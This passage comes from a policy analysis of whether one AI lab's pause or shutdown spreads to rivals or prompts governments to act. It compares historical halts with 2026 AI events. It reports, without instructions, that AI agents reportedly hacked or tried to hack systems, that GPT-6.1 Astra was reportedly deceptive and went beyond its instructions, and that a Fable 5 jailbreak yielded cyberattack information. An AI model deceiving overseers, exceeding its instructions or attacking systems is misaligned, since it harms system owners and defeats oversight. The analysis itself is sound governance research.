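OpenAI's reporting may also have been incomplete. Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered questions about it when Kahn wrote. If outsiders can't be sure what prompted a pause, they can't judge whether the lab fixed the problem before restarting, and rivals have a poor basis for deciding whether their own models need the same treatment.

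Anthropic said that pacing across the field should be "legible and verifiable", and invited evaluators in. But no outsider could confirm that all the leading labs had slowed down together, because the labs had no agreement to check.

### How the three views fare

OpenAI's case gives little support to the view that one lab's shutdown leads others to stop. No frontier lab cited OpenAI's pause or cancelled model as its reason for stopping comparable work. Anthropic's pauses in August had other causes, according to the company. Information about the hack, some safeguards, and a willingness to talk about slowing down did spread between labs.

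Dickens can fairly object that OpenAI gave up far too little. Its first pause lasted two weeks, it kept selling its products, and it replaced the cancelled model within two months. The pauses were also weak signals because everybody already knew about the hack when OpenAI announced the first one. Rivals learned little more about the danger from hearing that the company had stopped for a while to fix its security. They would learn more if a lab closed over something it had found privately. The events of 2026 are fairly good evidence that rivals won't copy a short pause after a public accident, but weak evidence about how they would respond to a closure.

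Rivals carried on, as people who think a lone shutdown only changes which lab leads had expected. But OpenAI did not lose its lead, if its description of Astra is accurate, although a pause this short was never likely to set it back much. OpenAI also still had a say in the debate, and Altman addressed the UN Security Council in the week of the second pause.

The third view, that labs follow only if they have agreed to beforehand, fits best. The labs had no agreement, none of them followed OpenAI, and those that kept going said they wanted an agreement. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic holds a version of this view and is also one of the rivals used to test it. A company that says it will stop only as part of a coordinated plan, and then doesn't stop when there is no plan, has made its own prediction come true. Anthropic's delay in November even counts slightly against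 the strictest form of the view, since it accepted six weeks or more without a promise from anyone. Since no lab was bound to follow another, the events of 2026 also provide no evidence about whether the labs would have kept such a promise.

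## When one actor's withdrawal spread in other technologies, and when it did not

Rivals have had only a few months to react to OpenAI's pauses in 2026, but other technologies have much longer records. Scientists, companies and regulators have halted dangerous work before, and in several famous cases others stopped too. But only one of the cases below involved rival companies following a company that had stopped alone, and those rivals gave up very little.

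### Scientists who agreed to wait

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. His decision had little effect on anyone else's work. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria, and other labs wanted to use it.

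In April 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues decided to ask every lab to hold off on the riskiest experiments until an international conference could assess them. Time's *DOOMSDAY* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The journal Science published the request on 26 July. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but all of them complied, and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

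The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 the conference met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued its own rules for grant-holders in 1976, which prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

Berg's private decision in 1971 achieved much less than the public request in 1974. The two are hard to compare, because few people heard about the first decision and many more labs could do the work by 1974. But unlike a lone decision, the request asked everybody to stop at the same time and gave a time for a meeting to decide what came next. Boyer and Cohen both signed it, so a lab that waited knew that the people most likely to overtake it were waiting too.

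Scientists also gave up fairly little by waiting. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension already present between safety and commercial hopes, and Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in the middle of the moratorium. But nobody was selling anything made with the method yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, which turned the method into a business, in 1976. A scientist who complied lost some months on one kind of experiment and could work on others in the meantime. Berg probably suffered more than most, since his warning also brought threats of regulation and a public outcry, as Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts.

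Flu researchers began a similar pause in January 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. During the uproar over whether to publish the results, 40 researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*. Fouchier said that all 40 also signed the letter that ended it (MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*). The letter supported restarting only in countries that had dealt with the biosafety issues, CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported. The United States hadn't finished doing so, so researchers with American funding had to wait longer.

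The pause did give the US government time to write rules. Collins and Fauci, who ran the NIH and its infectious disease institute, applauded the researchers for providing "time for thoughtful consideration". In February 2013 the US health department adopted a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund. In October 2014 the government went much further and stopped new funding for some experiments on flu and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. That three-year halt is harder to credit to the researchers, though, because it followed a summer in which federal labs had mishandled anthrax and flu samples.

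In both cases specialists agreed to stop together, while the public and their funders were watching. This resembles coordinated pausing more than Dickens's lone shutdown. The cases are good evidence that a few dozen scientists can hold to a voluntary pause for a year, but weak evidence about whether they would have followed one lab.

### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

Of these cases, facial recognition comes closest to one company's withdrawal spreading to its rivals. On Monday 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. It opposed the technology's use for "mass surveillance" and "racial profiling" (EPIC, *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance*, 2020). On Wednesday Amazon barred the police from using its software, Rekognition, for a year. On Thursday Microsoft's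 president, Brad Smith, said that the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020).

Amazon and Microsoft, both much larger competitors, acted within three days of IBM's exit, but they were also responding to the protests. Campaigners had been pressing Amazon over police use of Rekognition for two years, and Microsoft had wanted a law since 2018. IBM's exit may well have hurried them, since reporters and campaigners could now ask every other supplier why it was still selling. It is hard to say whether they would have acted anyway a week or two later.

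IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each gave up little. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the overall market for facial recognition, according to Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* (2020), so IBM was leaving a business in which it was already behind. Amazon was a small supplier to the police. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, searched public records and found only two American agencies that had used or tested Amazon's Rekognition (OPB's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*). She called Amazon's decision "an important symbolic step". Microsoft promised not to start selling to American police departments, which it said it wasn't doing at the time.

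Companies that depended on police customers did not follow IBM out of the market. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* notes that other suppliers stayed. One was Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs collected from the internet and would have lost its main business by leaving.

Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and Congress never passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for. IBM's position was narrower than it first sounded. In 2023 it took a British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching, which it said was consistent with its promise. Amazon's and Microsoft's restrictions covered sales to only one group of customers, and neither company had promised to stop developing the technology.

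### How regulators grounded the 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Less than five months earlier, another 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board. China's regulator grounded the model the next day, on 11 March. Chinese airlines had 97 of the planes, about a quarter of those in service, but FlightGlobal observed that the rest of the industry could still attribute China's decision to politics.

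Over the next two days, more countries banned the MAX. They included Britain and Australia, which normally deferred to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on whether an American plane was safe. The European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. When New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam joined in, Fortune (2019) wrote that they were helping to legitimise China's early decision. American officials at first said there was "no basis" for a grounding, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019). The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, hours after Canada acted.

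This looks a lot like Granovetter's threshold model, with each grounding making the next one easier. The FAA, however, said it changed its mind because new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. Both explanations are probably partly right. Regulators with little technical evidence of their own were presumably influenced more by what other regulators did.

The incentives were the reverse of those in an AI race, where the last lab to stop training has the market to itself. A regulator that is the last to ground a plane gains nothing by waiting, and takes the blame if another one crashes. Airlines and Boeing, rather than the regulator, pay most of the cost of a grounding.

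Boeing did not start the halt to 737 MAX flights. Its chief executive defended the plane in a call with President Trump while other countries were banning it. Its main competitor, Airbus, kept building planes, and nobody expected it to stop, because its planes did not have the flight-control software that contributed to the crashes. The halt spread between regulators but not to Airbus.

It also lasted longer than either of the scientists' moratoriums. American airlines could not fly the plane again until the FAA lifted the order after 20 months. Work after the order identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the accidents (FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022)). Boeing's deliveries to Chinese airlines stopped for more than four years, according to a Reuters timeline in The Fiji Times' *Boeing 737 MAX returns to China*.

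### Why most driverless-car companies kept driving

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped all its self-driving tests. Two days later Toyota suspended its own tests on public roads, citing concern for its drivers rather than doubt about its technology. Quartz's *Despite Uber’s fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests* quoted Toyota as saying the accident "may have an emotional effect on our test drivers".

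The chip company Nvidia, which supplied Uber, paused its own road tests the following week to learn from the incident and see what the investigation found (Smith's *NVIDIA Pauses Self-Driving Vehicle Testing* (2018)). Nvidia also confirmed that its driving system had not been in Uber's car. Boston asked another company, nuTonomy, to stop briefly. BMW said the accident would not affect its project (AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018)). Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, announced that it would add up to 20,000 cars (The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*).

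After the crash, Arizona's governor suspended only Uber's testing, although Waymo, Intel and Cruise were also testing in the state (Korosec, 2018). The rivals who carried on could reasonably say that the crash was Uber's fault. Investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving, and that the human safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash.

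In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a part of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars in the rest of the country, saying it needed to "rebuild public trust" (Fortune (2023)).

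Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco and Phoenix and was starting up in Los Angeles. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's cars had been in 46 collisions that year by early October, and Cruise's in 39. These totals suggest that regulators acted on one terrible crash, and on how Cruise had reported it, more than on a general worry about driverless taxis. They don't show that the two fleets were equally safe, because they don't account for how far each drove or who was at fault.

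General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Of the cases in this section, this is the closest to a leading company shutting down. Its rival Waymo expanded, which fits the view that a lone shutdown only changes who leads. But the case is a poor test of whether a closure can warn others of danger, because General Motors blamed cost and competition.

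Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and was restoring the service by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November three of its cars entered another closed section, near San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless service there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

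The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It had not resumed them by 30 November, when Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) appeared. The halt therefore spread to other states, but only within one company.

Tesla brought its driverless Cybercab to Dallas on 19 November, two days after California's order became public (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). The launch is weak evidence about whether a withdrawal spreads, because Tesla may have had little freeway service to pause. In September, a Cybercab took 70 minutes to make a 10-minute trip in Austin because it couldn't use highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*). Companies that build self-driving trucks for highways, such as Aurora and Kodiak, would be a better test, but three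 weeks is a short time to judge them.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, had extended the lives of her country's reactors a few months earlier, but within days of the accident she took the seven oldest offline. In June the German parliament voted to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

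Other countries drew different conclusions. Switzerland gave up plans for new reactors but let its existing ones run, and Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, then went back to building more than any other country. France kept its reactors, Britain went on planning new ones, and the United States approved two new reactors in February 2012.

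It is hard to find a country that gave up nuclear power because Germany did. Switzerland had suspended its approvals for new plants before Germany shut any reactor, and Italy had already scheduled its referendum. All three countries were reacting to the Fukushima accident, and most governments responded to it with safety reviews.

Part of the difference was that closing reactors would cost Germany less than France, since Germany got a little over a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power and France got about three-quarters. Governments also disagreed about what the Fukushima accident had revealed. Merkel said that if such an accident could happen in a country as technically advanced as Japan, the remaining risk was greater than she had thought. A government that saw Fukushima as a failure to protect one plant from a tsunami had much less reason to close reactors far from the sea. Merkel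 also faced political pressure from a strong anti-nuclear movement, and her party had a difficult state election the month of the accident.

### Which conditions mattered

In the table, a shared fault means others had good reason to think their own product or experiment carried the same danger. An authority counts only if it could make others stop without a new law. For a defined end, "partly" usually means somebody set a condition for restarting but no date.

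| Case | Did others stop? | Few actors | Low cost of stopping | Shared fault | Visible compliance | Authority able to extend the halt | Defined end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| H5N1 research, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Facial recognition, 2020 | Two large rivals, for police sales | No | Yes, for those that stopped | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
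| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Yes, regulators | No | Yes, for regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Uber, 2018 | A few, briefly | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Waymo, 2026 | None known | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear power, 2011 | Some countries | No | Varied | Partly | Yes | No | No, in Germany |
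| Frontier AI, 2026 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

A shared fault and having little to lose by stopping best separate the first four cases, where the halt spread, from the next four, where it did not. All four halts that spread met both conditions. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but some of the differences within cases point the same way. Nvidia paused while investigators were still working out what had gone wrong with the car of its customer Uber, while BMW, which had no such link to Uber, did not pause. Amazon stopped selling to police when it had few such sales, while Clearview, which depended on police sales, continued them.

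A shared fault isn't sufficient, because people also have to find the danger intolerable, and Meta's rivals did not when it withdrew Galactica.

Having fewer actors did not always make a withdrawal more likely to spread. Dozens of regulators grounded the 737 MAX in three days, while Waymo kept operating after the suspension of Cruise, the only other company running a large driverless taxi service in San Francisco. A small group does seem to help when people have to negotiate a halt, as the flu researchers did, but it helps much less if one member would profit by staying out.

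None of these halts started because compliance was visible. Anyone can see whether a taxi is on the road, but the taxi companies kept driving. Biologists could have secretly broken the 1974 moratorium, but apparently none did. They had a strong reason to comply, since scientists get little credit for an experiment they can't publish. Visibility probably matters more for sustaining a halt among people who don't trust each other, and none of the voluntary halts in the table had to last under those conditions.

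An authority with the power to extend a halt was not enough to make it spread either. Arizona and California could have stopped every driverless car on their roads, but each acted only against the company that had caused the trouble. When an authority did want a wider halt, it made the halt last much longer. The FAA grounded every 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months, far longer than Boeing or the airlines would have chosen.

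A defined end makes a halt easier to join, because people know roughly what they are giving up, but it can also make the halt very short. Biologists accepted the 1974 request partly because a conference would review it, and the conference then let most of them go back to work.

This evidence comes from famous cases, which makes halts look more likely to spread than they are. People still write about Asilomar because almost everyone stopped, which was very unusual. When a company drops a product and its rivals carry on, the case usually gets little attention. Knowing the outcome can also bias our judgment of the conditions that led to it. Because we know the biologists waited, we may assume they had little to lose by waiting.

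In September 2004 the drug company Merck voluntarily withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which had sales of about $2.5 billion a year, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Pfizer sold two drugs of the same type, Celebrex and Bextra, so it had a clear reason to worry about a shared fault, but it kept selling both. It withdrew Bextra the following April, when the US Food and Drug Administration asked it to, and Celebrex stayed on the market with a stronger warning. Pfizer had a lot to lose, and it waited for the regulator despite Merck's large sacrifice and the published evidence of danger.

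### How AI compares

The small number of actors seems to be the strongest reason to think a halt could spread in frontier AI. A halt by three American companies would cover the leading models, and adding the other large American and Chinese developers would still involve fewer actors than the 40 flu researchers. But the number would grow during a long halt, as weaker labs caught up and other people improved the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

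AI falls somewhere between the 737 MAX and driverless cars in how likely a fault in one system is to be present in others. Every 737 MAX had the same software, so they all had the same fault. Labs train different models, but with similar methods, and in 2026 both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions during tests. A lab can still test its own model, find milder behaviour and decide that the problem is mostly its competitor's, as Uber's rivals did.

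A lab's compliance is much harder to check than an airline's. A training run happens inside a data centre, and a lab, unlike a biologist, can profit from its work without publishing anything. Embedded evaluators could make compliance somewhat easier to check at the labs that admit them.

AI also has no regulator with an established power to halt every model of a certain type, as the FAA can with aircraft. The NIH could influence biologists because it paid for their work, but private investors pay for most frontier AI. The US government has acted against one model, Fable 5, but that doesn't show it could stop all comparable models. No national regulator can give orders to labs in both the United States and China.

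The conditions for ending a halt would be hard to define. The FAA had a list of seven safety issues and could test whether Boeing had fixed them. A lab that catches its model deceiving people may be able to remove the behaviour it saw without knowing whether the model has become honest or just better at hiding its deception. A fixed end date would avoid that judgement and probably make rivals more willing to join, but it might arrive before anyone had solved the problem.

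The analogy to AI is weakest on how much an actor gives up by stopping. In the successful cases, everyone who followed gave up very little. The biologists kept their labs and grants, Amazon kept its other customers, and the regulators who grounded the 737 MAX did not sell planes. A frontier lab that followed a rival's permanent halt would give up the work its investors are paying for. It would also fall further behind over time, because a lab that keeps going can use each model to help build the next. Waymo, by contrast, can return to the freeway with roughly the cars it had when it left. Clearview and Pfizer are closer to a frontier lab's position than Amazon or the biologists, and neither followed voluntarily.

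## What would make governments act

A government can force a company to stop. In the earlier example with three labs, A's shutdown gave B no reason to follow, because C would have carried on and taken the market. A law that also stopped C would solve that problem. A government wouldn't lose customers to a competitor by ordering a halt, but it may want the economic growth and military power that AI could bring, and may fear that another country would get them first.

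### Does a shutdown work like a disaster?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that makes officials pay attention to a problem they had neglected. Thomas Birkland, who studied how American policy changed after earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, limited the term to sudden, fairly rare events that the public and policy-makers learn of at about the same time. The event must also harm a particular place or group, or reveal that greater harm is possible. John Kingdon, whose work in the 1980s made the idea well known, thought that attention alone rarely produces a law, because somebody must also have a workable proposal ready and the political mood must favour it.

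A leading lab's shutdown would fit much of this definition. It would be rare and sudden, everyone would hear about it on the same day, and the lab would be warning of greater harm to come. But if the lab stopped in time, there would be no victims, and the public would have to judge from the lab's word and whatever evidence it published whether something terrible might have happened.

Averted harm can lead to a law, as it did in the United States in 1962. The Food and Drug Administration had held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, so few Americans took it. In Europe and elsewhere, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. After Americans learned of their near miss, Congress revived a stalled bill and within months passed much stricter rules for all new drugs. The near miss was persuasive because people could see what had happened abroad, and Congress could act quickly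 because Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years on the bill. If a lab closed over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, it would have no such victims to point to.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that something close to a shutdown of AI research would follow if the public could blame millions of deaths on a large technology company. Some people doubt that governments would respond even to a disaster. They say governments did little to prevent the next pandemic after Covid killed millions of people. The essay calls Covid the wrong comparison because there is no industry to blame when people die of a disease that seems natural. It instead cites the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which didn't conclusively kill anyone. According to the essay, that accident let anti-nuclear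 campaigners win rules so strict that new American reactors stopped making economic sense.

The essay probably overstates the effect of Three Mile Island, because American utilities had been cancelling reactors for years before the accident as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. But its point about blame has held up fairly well. It argued that American laboratories doing gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous or easier to spread, escaped new curbs after Covid because the pandemic had not come from them. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until new rules were ready. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from, but his administration had already settled on the theory that it leaked from a Chinese laboratory.

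One reader of the essay objected that if a nuclear warhead went off in a city, some experts might blame an AI while others blamed hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there might be a fairly convincing case that an AI was to blame, but the public would have lost interest and nobody would know which one. Another reader pointed out that pressure against nuclear power had left military uses largely alone, and argued that governments might likewise stop the public from buying powerful chips while the labs carried on. A third expected a disaster to end the most advanced projects, but thought others would start later in secret or in other countries, perhaps with less chance of making AI safe.

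One reader agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation but worried that small ones wouldn't. Small ones seem more likely because weaker models could cause them. The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 counts as a small disaster. It alarmed people in the industry and Congress, but no federal law requiring labs to slow down has followed.

A shutdown would avoid the first objection, because the lab itself would say which model was dangerous. But it would provoke little of the anger that the essay relies on, since voters have little reason to punish a company for stopping in time. A shutdown therefore seems most likely to make a government act when people have already seen a similar model do harm and a bill is pending.

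### How the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market, although no lab had shut one down first. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

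The government's letter didn't detail its concern. Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, and had told the administration. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that this raised White House concern about China's access to the model. Anthropic understood that the researchers got round the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") mostly by asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

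Officials seem to have wanted Anthropic to act on its own first. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026) reports their complaint that when they called Amodei about the jailbreak, he didn't take it seriously enough and explained why he saw no need to switch the model off. If that is right, the government stepped in after the lab declined to withdraw its model.

Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay urging the government to take the power to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his proposal for mandatory testing. Anthropic said it still supported such a power, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process.

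Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The government did not impose this much wider halt, which would have stopped releases but not training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, stayed on sale, and so did Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but Mowshowitz also thought both models could easily find the flaws. If they were right, the government acted against the model that someone had reported to it and left alone others with the same ability.

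The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic could keep working on later models throughout. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's notice, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Fable 5 returned the next day with added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some users then complained that Fable 5 had become worse at ordinary coding and basic biology.

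### What rivals did while Fable 5 was away

OpenAI was the next company to hold back a model, at the US government's request. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) that two White House offices wanted GPT-5.6 released at first only to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI confirmed the delay the next day, according to Reuters. Altman told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases.

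SiliconANGLE (2026) thought the confrontation with Anthropic over Fable 5 appeared to have set the template for how the government handled new models. However, Axios' source said that officials intervened in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models. Both explanations could be true. The capability gave officials a reason to ask, and seeing Anthropic lose its best product probably made it harder for OpenAI to refuse.

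The request had no clear legal force. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the limits on GPT-5.6, but a White House official denied giving OpenAI approval, saying it needed none. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the government.

Companies that the government didn't approach kept releasing models. Within a week of Fable 5's suspension, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it said ranked between two recent versions of Claude Opus at coding. Meta and Musk's AI company released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

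The two American holds are good evidence that a government can make leading labs wait, within hours if it issues an order, but weaker evidence that it can stop the development of a dangerous capability. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they give officials no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model with American staff. Officials also did not ask either lab to stop training.

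### Can any government action be traced to a lab's shutdown?

Governments did a good deal about AI in 2026, but most of it has a better explanation than one lab's restraint.

| When in 2026 | What happened | Most likely prompt | Did it stop any AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | US executive order on voluntary testing before release | Security worries about powerful models | No |
| 12 June | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | It suspended use for up to 19 days |
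| 25 June | News of the US request to limit GPT-5.6 | The model's hacking ability | It delayed public release by about two weeks |
| September | Sanders and Casar's bill | Fear of superintelligence after the summer's incidents | No |
| 25–26 September | US-China dialogue and incident channel | A summit between the two presidents | No |
| 29 September | White House accord | AI agents' break-ins | No |

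*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the executive order to 1 June, so it came before every withdrawal and pause in the table's period. The September actions are more interesting because they came after OpenAI announced its first training pause.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the only item in the table that would make every American lab stop. The bill has not become law, and Reason magazine reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Sanders was already pushing for a ban in early September, so OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of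 the month can't have prompted his effort.

President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The two governments also agreed to work on crisis communications between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. OpenAI announced its second pause on the last day of the visit, so the pause had almost no time to affect the agreement.

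The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might look like a response to GPT-6.1 Astra, because Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September, the day after news of the cancellation. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

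1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The companies also promised to make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which suggests that the summer's break-ins were the main cause. Both Mascellino and Basu connect the accord to that run of incidents. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults were deception and going beyond its instructions, and one day is very little time to draft an agreement and gather the leaders of six companies.

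The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Nothing in the accord's four layers requires a lab to pause when another lab finds a dangerous model. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could eventually discuss such a rule at those meetings. The accord also mentions that laws or regulations might make sense later.

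At the time, the White House wanted the companies to keep building. According to Basu, the accord's first message was to "press ahead", and Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Sacks's reaction suggests how a voluntary shutdown could make a government less likely to act. If a lab finds a dangerous model and cancels it, officials who dislike regulation can say that the industry has shown it can control itself. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" the day after news broke that OpenAI had cancelled a model, though there is no evidence that he had the cancellation in mind. A lab that hoped its shutdown would lead to a law would need to say clearly that its rivals might not do the same.

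### Laws that could widen a shutdown

A regulator could turn one lab's discovery into a wider halt if it learned about the danger, could test other labs' models for it, and had the power to stop them. Existing laws partly cover these conditions.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers the first part. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

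However, California's law requires labs to report most kinds of incident only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophe has begun. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to bring it out. A lab that discovers a danger in such a test and shuts the model down may therefore have nothing to report. When a lab does file a report, the public has no right to see it, so rivals might not learn anything. The law also doesn't give California the power to stop other labs' models.

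The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on makers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask the maker to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the maker refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a risk across the EU.

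If lab A withdrew a model and published tests showing why, the panel could warn the Commission that lab B's model has the same capability. The Commission could then evaluate B's model and ask B to withdraw it. This is probably the clearest legal route from one lab's shutdown to another's. But it works one model at a time, and the powers are only four months old. They also cover only models on the European market, so B could withdraw its model from Europe and keep using it in the United States to build a better one. If B had published the model's weights, a recall would not remove the copies other people had already downloaded.

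Amodei's proposed legislation would fill several of these gaps. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists his principles:

1. A lab would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
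3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
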